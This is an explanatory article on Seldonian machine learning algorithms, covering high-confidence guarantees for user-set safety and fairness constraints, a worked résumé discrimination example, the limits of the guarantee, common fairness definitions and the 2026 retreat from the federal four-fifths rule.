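# Safety and fairness constraints set by stakeholders, with high-confidence guarantees, in machine learning

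## Why ordinary training does not keep a model within limits set by others

Seldonian algorithms are machine learning methods that let users define unsafe or unfair behavior. Such an algorithm returns a trained model only if it can establish from the data, with high confidence, that the model stays within the stated limit; otherwise it returns no model. Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed the approach with colleagues between 2015 and 2019, and other researchers have developed different methods with similar guarantees. All of these methods are needed because ordinary training does not ensure that a model stays within limits set by others.

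In machine learning, a model is a rule with adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output, for instance a résumé score into a prediction of how well someone will do the job. A learning algorithm sets those numbers using training data, a collection of past cases with known outcomes. It compares possible settings by a score, and the formula for that score is called the objective function. For predicting a quantity, the usual choice is the mean squared error, which is the average over all cases of the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training then searches for the setting with the smallest error. If the output is an action instead of a prediction, researchers call the model a policy. One example is a formula that calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal.

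Stakeholders, users and designers have different roles, though one person can hold several. Stakeholders are everyone with a legitimate say in what counts as harm or unfairness, including the people the model's decisions affect. The user applies a learning algorithm to a problem and enters the limits it must stay within. Users are often experts in a field such as medicine or lending, and the decisions may never affect them personally. The designer is the machine learning expert who builds the algorithm and must ensure that it stays within any limit a user enters. In hiring, the stakeholders include the applicants, the user might be an analyst in a personnel department, and the designer may have written the software years earlier without seeing any résumés.

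*AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst research group's introduction to its own work, argues that most users lack training in statistics and can't reasonably be expected to keep a model well behaved. When a model does harm, designers should therefore ask how they could have built the algorithm so that the user could have prevented it, rather than what the user did wrong. In this approach, the user still decides what counts as harm, and other stakeholders' concerns reach the algorithm only if the user enters them.

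### The résumé example

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) uses a small artificial example to show how a fair-looking procedure goes wrong. An employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Each record contains a score for the quality of the résumé and a score for the aptitude the person later showed. Aptitudes average 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The résumé score equals the true aptitude plus random noise with the same spread for everyone. The employer fits a straight line that predicts aptitude from the résumé score alone, since new résumés do not usually state the group.

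The discrimination statistic, the measure of unfairness used here, is the average error (prediction minus true aptitude) in group A, minus the average error in group B. A model can score zero and still give group A higher predictions, because group A does have higher aptitudes in this example. The statistic moves away from zero when a model underestimates one group's aptitudes more than the other's.

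Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 such sets of records and fitted each by least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest mean squared error. The statistic averaged −0.67, in favor of group B, on a scale where aptitudes mostly run from −3 to 3. More records would not help, because even with unlimited data the fitted line would predict an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score. The average member of group A has an aptitude and a résumé score of 1, so the line predicts 0.67, a third of a point too low. For the average member of group B, whose aptitude is −1, it predicts −0.67, a third of a point too high.

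Least squares behaves this way because the résumé scores are noisy. An applicant with a very high score has probably had some luck, so the most accurate guess is closer to the overall average, which is zero. Least squares therefore shrinks every prediction by a third towards zero. Because group A's own average is 1, this makes its predictions too low on average, while group B's are too high.

Simple algebra shows how much accuracy is lost by undoing this. A line through the origin with slope *a* has a discrimination statistic of 2(*a* − 1) and a mean squared error of 3*a*² − 4*a* + 2.

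| Slope | Mean error, group A | Mean error, group B | Discrimination statistic | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (least squares) | −0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Equal treatment in this sense raises the squared error by half. An algorithm that minimizes only squared error will always produce the result in the first row.

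The same effect occurs with other numbers. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that adding the same noise to everyone's features makes a shared line misjudge groups with different averages, even with infinite data. With one feature, the gap in mean errors equals the noise's share of the total variance, times the true slope, times the difference between the group averages. For the résumés that is 1/3 × 1 × 2, or 0.67 again. They also found that extra noise widened the gap in losses on real records of school students and of crime in US communities, where the groups differ, but not on law school records, where the groups have similar averages and spreads.

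The résumé example is extreme because its two groups lie two standard deviations apart. By the same formula, groups closer together would produce a smaller gap. Gaps also occur in practice, though. When Thomas and colleagues used three standard methods to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams, all three tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The mean errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

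### Why the user cannot simply fix the cause

The gap has none of the usual causes. The groups are the same size, the records contain no bias against anyone, and the sample is not too small.

The best predictor would still discriminate even if it were not restricted to a straight line. It is a gentle curve, *x*/2 + ½ tanh(*x*/2) for a résumé score of *x*, and its discrimination statistic is about −0.65. Thomas and colleagues also conclude that the straight line is not to blame, but they mistakenly argue that two thirds of the score is the best predictor of any shape, when it is only the best straight line.

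The remaining explanation is that the line ignores group membership. Fitting a separate line for each group brings the statistic to zero, given enough data. But the employer then has to know each new applicant's group, and small samples can still mislead. In a variant with five people per group, the statistic averaged 0.42 even with separate lines. Khani and Liang also describe, in general terms, how a model with access to group membership treats people with the same true ability differently. With the résumé numbers, an applicant from group A would receive a full point more than an applicant from group B with an identical résumé. Many stakeholders would consider that the worse unfairness. The choice is theirs, but an analyst needs to know a fair amount of statistics even to see that there is one.

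### A penalty weight against a tolerance

The common remedy changes the objective function but does not address the cause. The algorithm minimizes the squared error plus λ times the size of the discrimination statistic, where the user picks the penalty weight λ. Increasing λ reduces the size of the statistic but increases the squared error.

It is hard to choose the right λ. Suppose the employer wants to hold the gap to 0.1. Thomas and colleagues put the necessary λ at about 4.9, which they read off a plot made from 1,000 simulated training sets. An employer has one set of records and no such plot. In an earlier version of the same work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) considered a user whose λ is off by a factor of two. At 2.45 the gap stays well above 0.1, and at 9.8 it is small enough but the predictions are needlessly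 poor.

Even the figure of 4.9 is uncertain. The caption to the 2017 plot gives 4.0 where the text gives 4.9, and minimizing the printed formula by hand gives 0.85. The trouble with λ is that none of these numbers would look wrong to a reader. It sets how much squared error to accept for a given reduction in unfairness, and few people have a feel for that trade-off.

A tolerance, written ε, is easier to think about. If ε is 0.1, the mean errors of the two groups may differ by at most a tenth of a point of aptitude. An applicant or a union can dispute that number without knowing how the algorithm works.

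Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They grant that penalties can work when the problem is convex, which roughly means that its error surface is a single bowl. In a convex problem, such as the résumé example, a right penalty weight exists, though someone still has to find it. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so there may be no right weight to find.

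Their example is to minimize cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is *x* = arcsin ε. If we instead minimize cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, any weight *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives *x* = 0, which keeps sin *x* below the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. No weight gives *x* = arcsin ε.

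Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at or below about 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training to meet the 70% target did so at 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but every attempt requires a full training run.

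Their other argument is about accountability, and it matters more when someone other than the person training the model sets the limit. Anyone can lower a penalty weight and call it routine tuning, but if a stated tolerance is raised from 0.1 to 0.2, stakeholders can see the change and contest it.

Penalties are still useful for preferences that people are willing to trade off. In the diabetes case, Thomas and colleagues would weigh a lower total dose of insulin against good blood sugar control, but the algorithm should not accept an increase in dangerously low blood sugar in exchange for any benefit.

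Setting a tolerance is not enough either. The employer could tell the algorithm to consider only lines with a gap of at most 0.1, but the true gap depends on all future applicants, and the algorithm has only the records. A line can show no gap in a small sample and a large one among the people who apply next year. Ramirez and colleagues list this among the objections to their own position and reply that it applies equally to penalties. That is true, so the user has no assurance with either method. The Seldonian framework addresses this by having the user state a second number, δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit.

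### Where the framework came from

The idea began in reinforcement learning, which trains policies, and online advertising was an early application. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower bound on a new policy's performance from data collected under other policies, so that a bad policy can be identified without being used. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) used this bound in a learning algorithm. The user sets a minimum performance and a value of δ, and the algorithm returns either a policy or "No Solution Found". The user could constrain only performance. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues allowed constraints on measures of harm that the user defines, extended the idea to regression, and introduced the name. The 2019 *Science* paper added classification, which sorts cases into categories.

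The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas says that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require certainty that no human will be harmed, and that robots can't act because they can never be certain. Seldon instead reasons about safety using probabilities.

Thomas and colleagues leave two problems outside their framework: giving machines morality or human-like values, and preventing harms that the user never considered. Users are more likely to run into the second. For example, if an employer limits only the gap between men and women, the algorithm will not add a limit on the gap between older and younger applicants.

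## What the guarantee promises and what it does not

Suppose the employer in the résumé example sets the tolerance, ε, at 0.1 and the failure allowance, δ, at 5%. Thomas and colleagues combine the two numbers in a behavioral constraint:

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

In the formula, *D* is the data and *a* is the algorithm, so *a*(*D*) is the model that the algorithm returns when run on those data. The constraint function *g* assigns the model a number, which is above zero if the model behaves in a way the user has ruled out. For the employer, *g* is the size of the discrimination statistic minus 0.1. The least squares line has a *g* of 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, which breaks the limit. The line with a slope of 0.95 has a *g* of exactly zero, so it just stays within the limit. Pr stands for probability, so with a δ of 0.05 the model must stay within the limit in at least 95% of runs.

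The gap in *g* is the true gap, which nobody knows for any line. The user only has to say how to measure it, and the algorithm must determine from the data whether a particular line's gap is likely to exceed the limit.

Users can enter several constraints, and they also want accurate models. Thomas and colleagues call the designer's full task a Seldonian optimization problem:

maximize *f*(*a*) over all *a* in 𝒜, subject to Pr(*g*ᵢ(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each *i* from 1 to *n*

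Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer considers, and *n* is the number of constraints, each with its own *g*ᵢ and δᵢ. The function *f* scores algorithms, not models. In regression, it could be the negative of the average squared error of the models an algorithm returns. Finding the algorithm with the highest score is usually intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to score high on *f*, even if it doesn't have the highest score. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms satisfy the constraints only approximately, because they rely on convenient statistical assumptions.

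### Why the probability belongs to the algorithm

The only randomness in the constraint comes from the data *D*, which include any random numbers the algorithm uses. The employer's 1,000 records are one draw from a large pool of possible applicants, and a different 1,000 would have produced a slightly different line. So δ limits how often the algorithm would fail over many such draws. If the employer repeatedly collected 1,000 new records and ran the algorithm on each set, at most about 5% of the runs would produce a line with too large a gap. *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) therefore treats safety as a property of the algorithm rather than of any one trained model.

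Thomas and colleagues considered two definitions of safety that look more direct than this one. The first requires the model itself to be safe with a probability of 95%. Nothing random is left once training has fixed the model's numbers. A given line either has a gap of at most 0.1 or it does not, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1. The requirement then amounts to picking the best of the safe models, and the user does not know which models are safe.

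The other approach is to keep every model that passes a safety test on the data at 95% confidence, then choose the most accurate. This gives a weaker guarantee, because each unsafe model has its own chance of passing by luck. Suppose 20 models are all slightly over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing. If those chances are independent, at least one model passes in 64% of runs. In general, the probability of returning an unsafe model can grow to min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of models under consideration.

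That figure is a worst case. The real figure is lower because models tested on the same records tend to pass or fail together, but selecting for accuracy tends to raise it. In the résumé example, every line through the origin with a slope between 0.67 and 0.95 breaks the limit and has a smaller squared error than any line that keeps it. If one of these lines passes by mistake, it will be chosen over every line that keeps the limit.

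The Seldonian constraint avoids this problem because its probability covers the whole procedure, including the search. The algorithm may return a model that exceeds the limit in at most 5% of runs, however many models it evaluates.

Learning theory has long used such guarantees. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the training data ("probably") and allows a small error on new cases ("approximately"). Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantee as similar in spirit, and δ has the same role in both. But PAC results normally concern prediction error, while a Seldonian constraint can concern any *g* the algorithm lets the user enter.

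### A probability of harm and a probability of failure

A constraint function can itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant. The user defines *g* to be at most zero only if the probability of a false negative, a malignant tumor that the network calls benign, is at most 0.1%. The failure allowance δ limits the probability of drawing training data that lead to a network with a false negative rate above 0.1%.

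The explanation switches to false positives halfway through, which must be a slip, because a network that calls every tumor benign has no false positives but misses every cancer.

UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial by Thomas's group, describes a nested constraint of this kind. If *U* is the undesirable outcome and *p* is the highest acceptable probability of it, the constraint is:

Pr(Pr(*U* | *a*(*D*)) ≤ *p*) ≥ 1 − δ

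The inner probability is over future patients, with the network held fixed, and the outer probability is over training data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as an example of a constraint. The 5% is *p*, and the user still has to choose δ.

A strict *p* does not make up for a loose δ, because the constraint puts no limit on how bad the network is in the runs that fail. In the worst case, the network misses every cancer in those runs. With a *p* of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, the chance that a malignant tumor goes undetected, averaged over training data and patients, could then be 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. A hospital that cares about this average needs a much smaller δ or one of the methods that limit expected loss directly.

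Chance-constrained programs, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1959, contain only the inner probability. They look for the best model θ for which Pr(*g*(θ, *W*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where *W* is the situation the model will meet. For example, an engineer might want a robot controller that harms nobody in 99.9% of the environments it could face. To check a controller, the engineer usually has to know how likely each environment is. Some variants need only a set of possible distributions or a supply of samples, but they tend to assume that the problem is convex. Thomas and colleagues knew of none that could handle the résumé example, where the employer has 1,000 records and doesn't know the distribution they came from. The outer probability covers the risk that those records are unrepresentative.

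### Several constraints at once

The definition of the Seldonian optimization problem sets a minimum probability for each constraint to hold, but not for all of them to hold together. Seldonian ML, the website for the group's software, has an example with two constraints on the mean squared error, each with a δ of 0.1. Each constraint holds with a probability of at least 0.9, but the definition alone ensures only 0.8 for the pair. With ten constraints, each with a δ of 0.05, the chance of returning a model that breaks at least one could be as high as 50%.

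A user who needs all ten constraints to hold together can divide the allowance and give each a δ of 0.005. The user can also merge constraints. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues define a single *g* that equals 0 if two constraints both hold and 1 otherwise. Most stakeholders probably have the joint guarantee in mind. Someone who hears that a lender's model is fair to women and to older people "with 95% confidence" will take the 95% to cover both.

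### No Solution Found

Sometimes no algorithm can meet the constraints by returning a model. There may be too few data, or the user may have set constraints that no model can satisfy. Suppose the employer wants the gap in mean errors and the gap in mean predictions both to be at most 0.1. Group A's average aptitude is 2 points higher than group B's, so the gap in predictions always equals the gap in errors plus 2, and no line can keep both gaps within 0.1.

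The framework counts the answer No Solution Found (NSF) as staying within every limit, by defining *g*(NSF) ≤ 0. The 2017 preprint mistakenly reverses the inequality, which would have made every NSF answer a failure. The 2019 paper corrects this.

An algorithm that always returns NSF is thus Seldonian for any *g* and any δ, even if it never looks at the data. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on *f*, which should give such an algorithm a low score. The label "Seldonian" is therefore no evidence that an algorithm is useful. One also has to know how often the algorithm returns a model, which Thomas and colleagues plot separately from how often it fails.

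NSF can still be the right answer. In one set of diabetes simulations, the constraint forbade any increase in high blood sugar. Each of the 27 available options either broke that constraint or did worse on the main objective, and the algorithm returned NSF in every trial.

The guarantee counts NSF as harmless by convention, but NSF is harmless in practice only if what happens next is acceptable. In the diabetes case, the patient stays on the doctor's current settings, which are the baseline policy. This cannot violate the constraint, which only forbids doing worse than the baseline. The employer's constraint, however, is an absolute limit of 0.1. If the current hiring method has a gap of 0.5, NSF leaves that gap in place, and the run still counts as a success.

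Other applications have no baseline. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable for applications that require a decision other than NSF. Giguere suggests that an algorithm built for one particular definition of safety may be better in such cases.

### All runs and returned models

Because NSF counts as a success, δ limits the failure rate across all runs, including those that return no model. The failure rate among returned models can be much higher. Suppose that every line the employer's algorithm proposes has a true gap just over the limit of 0.1, and that each has a 5% chance of passing the safety test by luck. Of 1,000 runs, about 950 end in NSF and 50 return a line. All 50 of those lines break the limit, but the guarantee still holds at a δ of 0.05 because only 5% of the runs failed.

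More generally, if an algorithm returns a model in a share *r* of its runs, the share of returned models that break the constraint can be as high as δ/*r*. For a δ of 0.05:

| Runs that return a model | Returned models that may break the limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | up to 5% |
| 50% | up to 10% |
| 20% | up to 25% |
| 10% | up to 50% |
| 5% or fewer | up to 100% |

Descriptions of the guarantee often leave unclear whether it covers every outcome or only new solutions. Thomas and colleagues explain that, over many training sets, at most roughly 100δ% of "the resulting solutions (models)" would behave undesirably, which is correct only if NSF counts as a solution. *Conformal Policy Control* describes the guarantee as covering "the deployed policy", which is correct if the phrase includes an old policy that stayed in place and meets the constraints, but not if it means only new policies.

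The case in the bottom row of the table arises only under rather special conditions. If the estimate of *g* is normally distributed, a candidate exactly at the limit passes a 5% test 5% of the time, but one a standard error above the limit passes only 0.4% of the time. Unsafe models that pass are therefore mostly close to the limit, measured in standard errors. With few records a standard error is large, so even these models may do real harm. Where good candidates exist, more data let more of them pass, and the bound falls back towards 5%. In 200 trials of their main diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a policy that increased low blood sugar, so the problem did not arise there.

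### Judging a single model

A regulator or job applicant usually has to judge one deployed model, knowing only that the algorithm returned it. They can conclude that the model either stays within the limit or came from a failed run, and that at most 5% of runs fail. This does not imply that the model has a 95% probability of being safe.

To get such a probability, they would need to know how often the algorithm proposes safe candidates, much as a doctor needs to know how common a disease is before interpreting a positive test. Suppose half of all candidates are safe, 80% of the safe ones pass, and 5% of the unsafe ones pass. About 6% of returned models are unsafe. If instead only one candidate in ten is safe and half of the safe ones pass, 47% of returned models are unsafe. The guarantee holds in both cases. A developer with a single data set cannot observe these shares, though simulations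 with similar data may give a rough idea.

The guarantee limits the chance of returning an unsafe model to δ for a single run of the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues note that over *k* runs, the chance of returning at least one unsafe model can rise to min{1, *k*δ}. Suppose an employer responds to every "No Solution Found" (NSF) by collecting new records and trying again, with fresh data for each test, as UMass requires. If every candidate is slightly over the limit and has a 5% chance of passing, the employer will get an unfair model after 20 attempts on average, even though each run met its guarantee. The final model doesn't reveal the earlier attempts, so a regulator would need the developer's log of every run, including those that ended in NSF.

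## Writing a stakeholder's concern as a measurable constraint

The guarantee covers only what *g* measures. If a bank's customers complain that it is unfair to women, somebody has to define a numerical measure of that unfairness before an algorithm can limit it. If the measure is badly chosen, the model can meet its constraint while the unfairness continues.

### From a complaint to a number

The complaint could mean that the bank refuses women more often than men. It could also mean that, among people who would have repaid, the bank refuses women more often than men. A model can fix one of these harms while making the other worse, so the user has to find out which one the customers mean.

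The user must also check whether the data can show the harm. For the first meaning, the bank needs only each applicant's sex and the decision. For the second, it also needs to know who would have repaid, which it can observe only for the people it lent to. If it has wrongly refused many women, it therefore lacks the repayment records that would show the mistake. The bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, or accept a constraint that covers only past borrowers.

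The stakeholder then chooses what to compare the measurement with. A fixed limit, such as a gap of at most five percentage points, means the same to everyone, and outsiders can check it. Alternatively, the constraint can require the new model to do no worse than the current one. This is often easier to meet, but it would let a bank whose gap is already 20 points keep that gap indefinitely.

Finally, the user sets ε and δ. In their experiment on Brazilian students' grades, Thomas and colleagues set ε at 0.05 grade points, about a sixth of the gap that the standard methods left. A tolerance of zero would not work, because no finite set of records can show that two rates are identical. The form of the tolerance also matters. A limit of 10 percentage points permits approval rates of 60% and 50%, which few people would find shocking, but it also permits rates of 12% and 2%, where one group is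 approved six times as often as the other.

### Three ways to enter g

In the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the user supplies a sample statistic *ĝ*(θ, *D*), a function that computes many independent estimates of the model θ's undesirable behavior from the data *D*. Each estimate is correct on average, and the constraint function *g*(θ) is their expected value. For the employer in the résumé example, each estimate could be the prediction error for a past applicant in group A, minus the error for one in group B, minus 0.1. A second constraint with the two groups swapped covers a gap in the other direction.

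Giguere points out that pairing wastes data. With 900 records from one group and 100 from the other, there are only 100 separate pairs, and 800 records go unused. Pairing also can't handle the ratio of two rates, because no simple average of records gives an unbiased estimate of a ratio.

Giguere therefore built an interface in which the user types a formula. It accepts any *g* of the form

*g*(θ) = *f*(φ₁(θ), …, φₖ(θ))

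where each φ is an average over the records that meet some condition, such as the approval rate among women. The function *f* can combine these averages with constants, the four arithmetic operations, absolute values, minimums and maximums. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, which documents the UMass group's software, gives this example:

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

PR is the positive rate, the share of people for whom the model predicts the positive class, and M and F are columns in the data that mark men and women. A parser, a program that breaks text into its grammatical parts, turns the line into a tree. The top of the tree is the subtraction of 0.15 from an absolute value. The next subtraction, between the two positive rates, is below the absolute value, and the rates themselves are at the bottom. Giguere's version then uses a second grammar to parse each rate and its condition,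 and it shows the user an error message if a name doesn't match any variable in the problem. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines the intervals up the tree into an upper bound on *g*.

Giguere checked those bounds on records of 5,278 people from the data that the news organization ProPublica gathered on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Giguere trained one model on all the records and drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 records each. For each of five fairness definitions, the bound was above the true value of *g* in at least 95% of the samples, as a δ of 0.05 requires.

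Users who prefer not to type a constraint can build it by dragging blocks. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D*, a lender wants the ratio of positive rates between men and women to be at least 0.9. The user clicks a ready-made constraint, swaps its 0.8 block for a 0.9 block, and enters 0.05 for δ.

This is convenient, but it is just as easy to enter the wrong constraint. The tutorial's data use the value 1 for a high credit risk, so the "positive rate" is the share of people the model marks as bad risks. Suppose a model marks 80% of men and 88% of women as bad risks. The ratio is 0.91, and the constraint holds. If the bank lends to everyone else, it approves 20% of men and 12% of women, a ratio of 0.6. Giguere's dissertation makes a similar mistake by swapping the formulas for two fairness definitions, equal opportunity and predictive equality. A parser can't catch such mistakes, because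 both versions are valid formulas. Someone should work through a small example by hand before trusting the constraint.

For policies, which make a series of decisions, the user can simply label bad outcomes. Take a school that assigns tutoring by a rule and wants to try another one. Each record is the history *H* of one student's year. The user gives the history a score *r*′(*H*) of −1 if the student dropped out and 0 otherwise. Thomas and colleagues then define

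*g*(θ) = E[*r*′(*H*) | θ₀] − E[*r*′(*H*) | θ]

where θ₀ is the current policy, θ is the new one, and E stands for the expected value. With these scores, *g* is the dropout rate under the new rule minus the rate under the old one. The school only has to recognize a bad year when it sees one. It doesn't need to know which rules cause bad years. The scores can also be graded, as in the diabetes experiment, where dangerously low blood sugar counted for extra. To set a fixed limit instead, the school would score each dropout as 1 and subtract the highest rate it accepts from the average.

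### Five definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness definitions, and five of them recur in this work. All five use simple rates. Let ŷ = 1 mean that the model accepts someone for a loan or an honors program, let *Y* = 1 mean that the person would in fact repay or do well, and let *T* be the person's group. Then, for each group:

- the positive rate (PR) is Pr(ŷ = 1 | *T*), the share of all applicants whom the model accepts;
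- the false negative rate (FNR) is Pr(ŷ = 0 | *T*, *Y* = 1), the share of good applicants whom it refuses;
- the false positive rate (FPR) is Pr(ŷ = 1 | *T*, *Y* = 0), the share of bad applicants whom it accepts.

Thomas and colleagues state most of the definitions as exact equalities. Giguere adds a tolerance, as a constraint requires:

| Definition | Constraint function *g* | What a lender would promise | What a school would promise |
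|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | abs(PR_A − PR_B) − ε | Men and women get loans at similar rates | Both groups get places at similar rates |
| Disparate impact | 0.8 − min(PR_A/PR_B, PR_B/PR_A) | The lower approval rate is at least 80% of the higher one | The lower admission rate is at least 80% of the higher one |
| Equal opportunity | abs(FNR_A − FNR_B) − ε | Men and women who would repay face similar odds of refusal | Capable students in both groups face similar odds of rejection |
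| Predictive equality | abs(FPR_A − FPR_B) − ε | Men and women who would default are equally likely to get a loan | Students who would struggle are equally likely to get in |
| Equalized odds | abs(FNR_A − FNR_B) + abs(FPR_A − FPR_B) − ε | Both kinds of error are similar for men and women | Both kinds of error are similar for the two groups |

The choice between equal opportunity and demographic parity depends partly on how far the user trusts the recorded outcomes. If teachers mark one group's work too harshly, the grades understate how many of its students are capable, and equal opportunity inherits the bias. Demographic parity ignores grades, which avoids this bias but also means a school could meet it by admitting the best students from one group and a random selection from the other.

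Some demands for fairness concern a model's inputs rather than rates. Disparate treatment, as machine learning researchers use the term, concerns only whether the model had access to an attribute such as race. A user can rule it out by deleting that column from the data, without defining a *g*. Deleting the column does little on its own, because other columns, such as zip codes, can stand in for race.

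### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 in the table comes from a rule used in American employment practice. A technical committee in California developed the rule in 1971, and the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures included it in 1978. Under the rule, if an employer hires half of its male applicants, it should hire at least two fifths of its female applicants.

The rule has recently lost most of its federal backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that the guidelines' approach conflicted with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The Office of Personnel Management then removed the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths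 rule* reports that on December 8 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the change was planned to take effect in January 2027 and that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

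Title VII has not changed, so workers can still sue over a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group. Former EEOC leaders also dispute the Justice Department's reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated such lawsuits as compatible with the ban on deliberate discrimination. Employers still have reason to limit the ratio, but they can no longer cite the EEOC for the number 0.8. Lenders and schools that use 0.8 borrowed it from hiring.

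Another difference is that an employer applying the rule compares observed hiring rates, whereas *g* refers to the true rates. A model with an observed ratio of 0.81 would usually fail a Seldonian test, because the true ratio could easily be below 0.8.

A user needs records of who belongs to which group to enter any of the five constraints. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes how, on the day of the vote on the guidelines, the EEOC ended the requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, said companies had used the figures to favor some groups in hiring. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Employers can still keep their own records.

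### Demands that conflict

Stakeholders may want different rows of the table, and often one model can't satisfy them all. Suppose that 80% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, a model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 76% of group A (0.9 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%) and 62% of group B (0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%).

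In general, when the error rates are equal, the gap in approvals is

PR_A − PR_B = (TPR − FPR) × (*b*_A − *b*_B)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR, and *b* is the share of a group that would repay. Here that is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 points. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model's approvals have nothing to do with repayment.

The same model violates another common definition of fairness, which requires approved applicants to default at the same rate in each group. About 5% of the people it approves in group A would default, compared with 13% in group B. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this conflict between the two definitions is unavoidable for any imperfect model when the groups' underlying rates differ.

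Thomas and colleagues say that a Seldonian algorithm faced with impossible demands should return NSF with high probability, which they compare to saying "I cannot do that." That is the right response to the two résumé constraints that no line could meet. In the lender's case, however, a model that approves everyone satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity, so the algorithm may return a useless model instead of NSF.

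Tolerances can also allow compromises that are easy to miss. If the lender accepts a 10-point gap in approvals, the formula allows TPR and FPR to differ by up to 0.5. The model could still approve 90% of the good applicants if it also approved 40% of the bad ones, twice as many as before. A lender who finds that unacceptable has to add constraints, such as a TPR of at least 0.88 and an FPR of at most 0.2. If error rates must also be equal across groups, no model can meet all the constraints, and the algorithm will probably return NSF.

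An NSF result doesn't include a reason. The Seldonian Toolkit advises users to try a longer search or different search settings first, and then to consider whether they have too little data or constraints that are too strict. It also suggests running the algorithm many times on resampled data to find the cause. In a case like the lender's, a few lines of algebra would reveal the conflict sooner, but people would still have to decide which demand to relax.

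### What an average can hide

Most of these constraints limit an average, and averages can hide serious harm. In the résumé example, a model could overrate half of group A by a full point and underrate the other half by a full point. The group's mean error would be zero, so these errors would not show up in the discrimination statistic.

The full formula of Thomas and colleagues can avoid this problem by applying a function *u* to each error before averaging, which sets how much errors of different sizes count. For simplicity, they use a *u* that leaves the errors unchanged. An employer could instead choose a *u* that ignores every error except underestimates of more than half a point, and *g* would then compare how often these underestimates occur in each group and how large they are.

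A limit on average harm can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 100 patients, and another does 100 units of harm to one patient and none to the rest. Both policies average 1 unit of harm per patient. A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst cases, can distinguish them. Over the worst 5% of cases, the CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second. Giguere says that the typed interface can technically express CVaR, but that confidence intervals designed for CVaR would work better. The interface can't express variance, a measure of spread, because variance is an average that depends on another average.

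A simpler option is to label only the severe outcomes and limit how often they happen, but this can require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that an outcome occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a user needs about 3,000 independent cases in which it never occurs.

An average can also hide how a small subgroup is treated. A lender that refuses 10% of creditworthy men and 10% of creditworthy women satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But the rate for women would still be 10% if the lender refused 48% of a minority that makes up 5% of the creditworthy women, and 8% of the rest.

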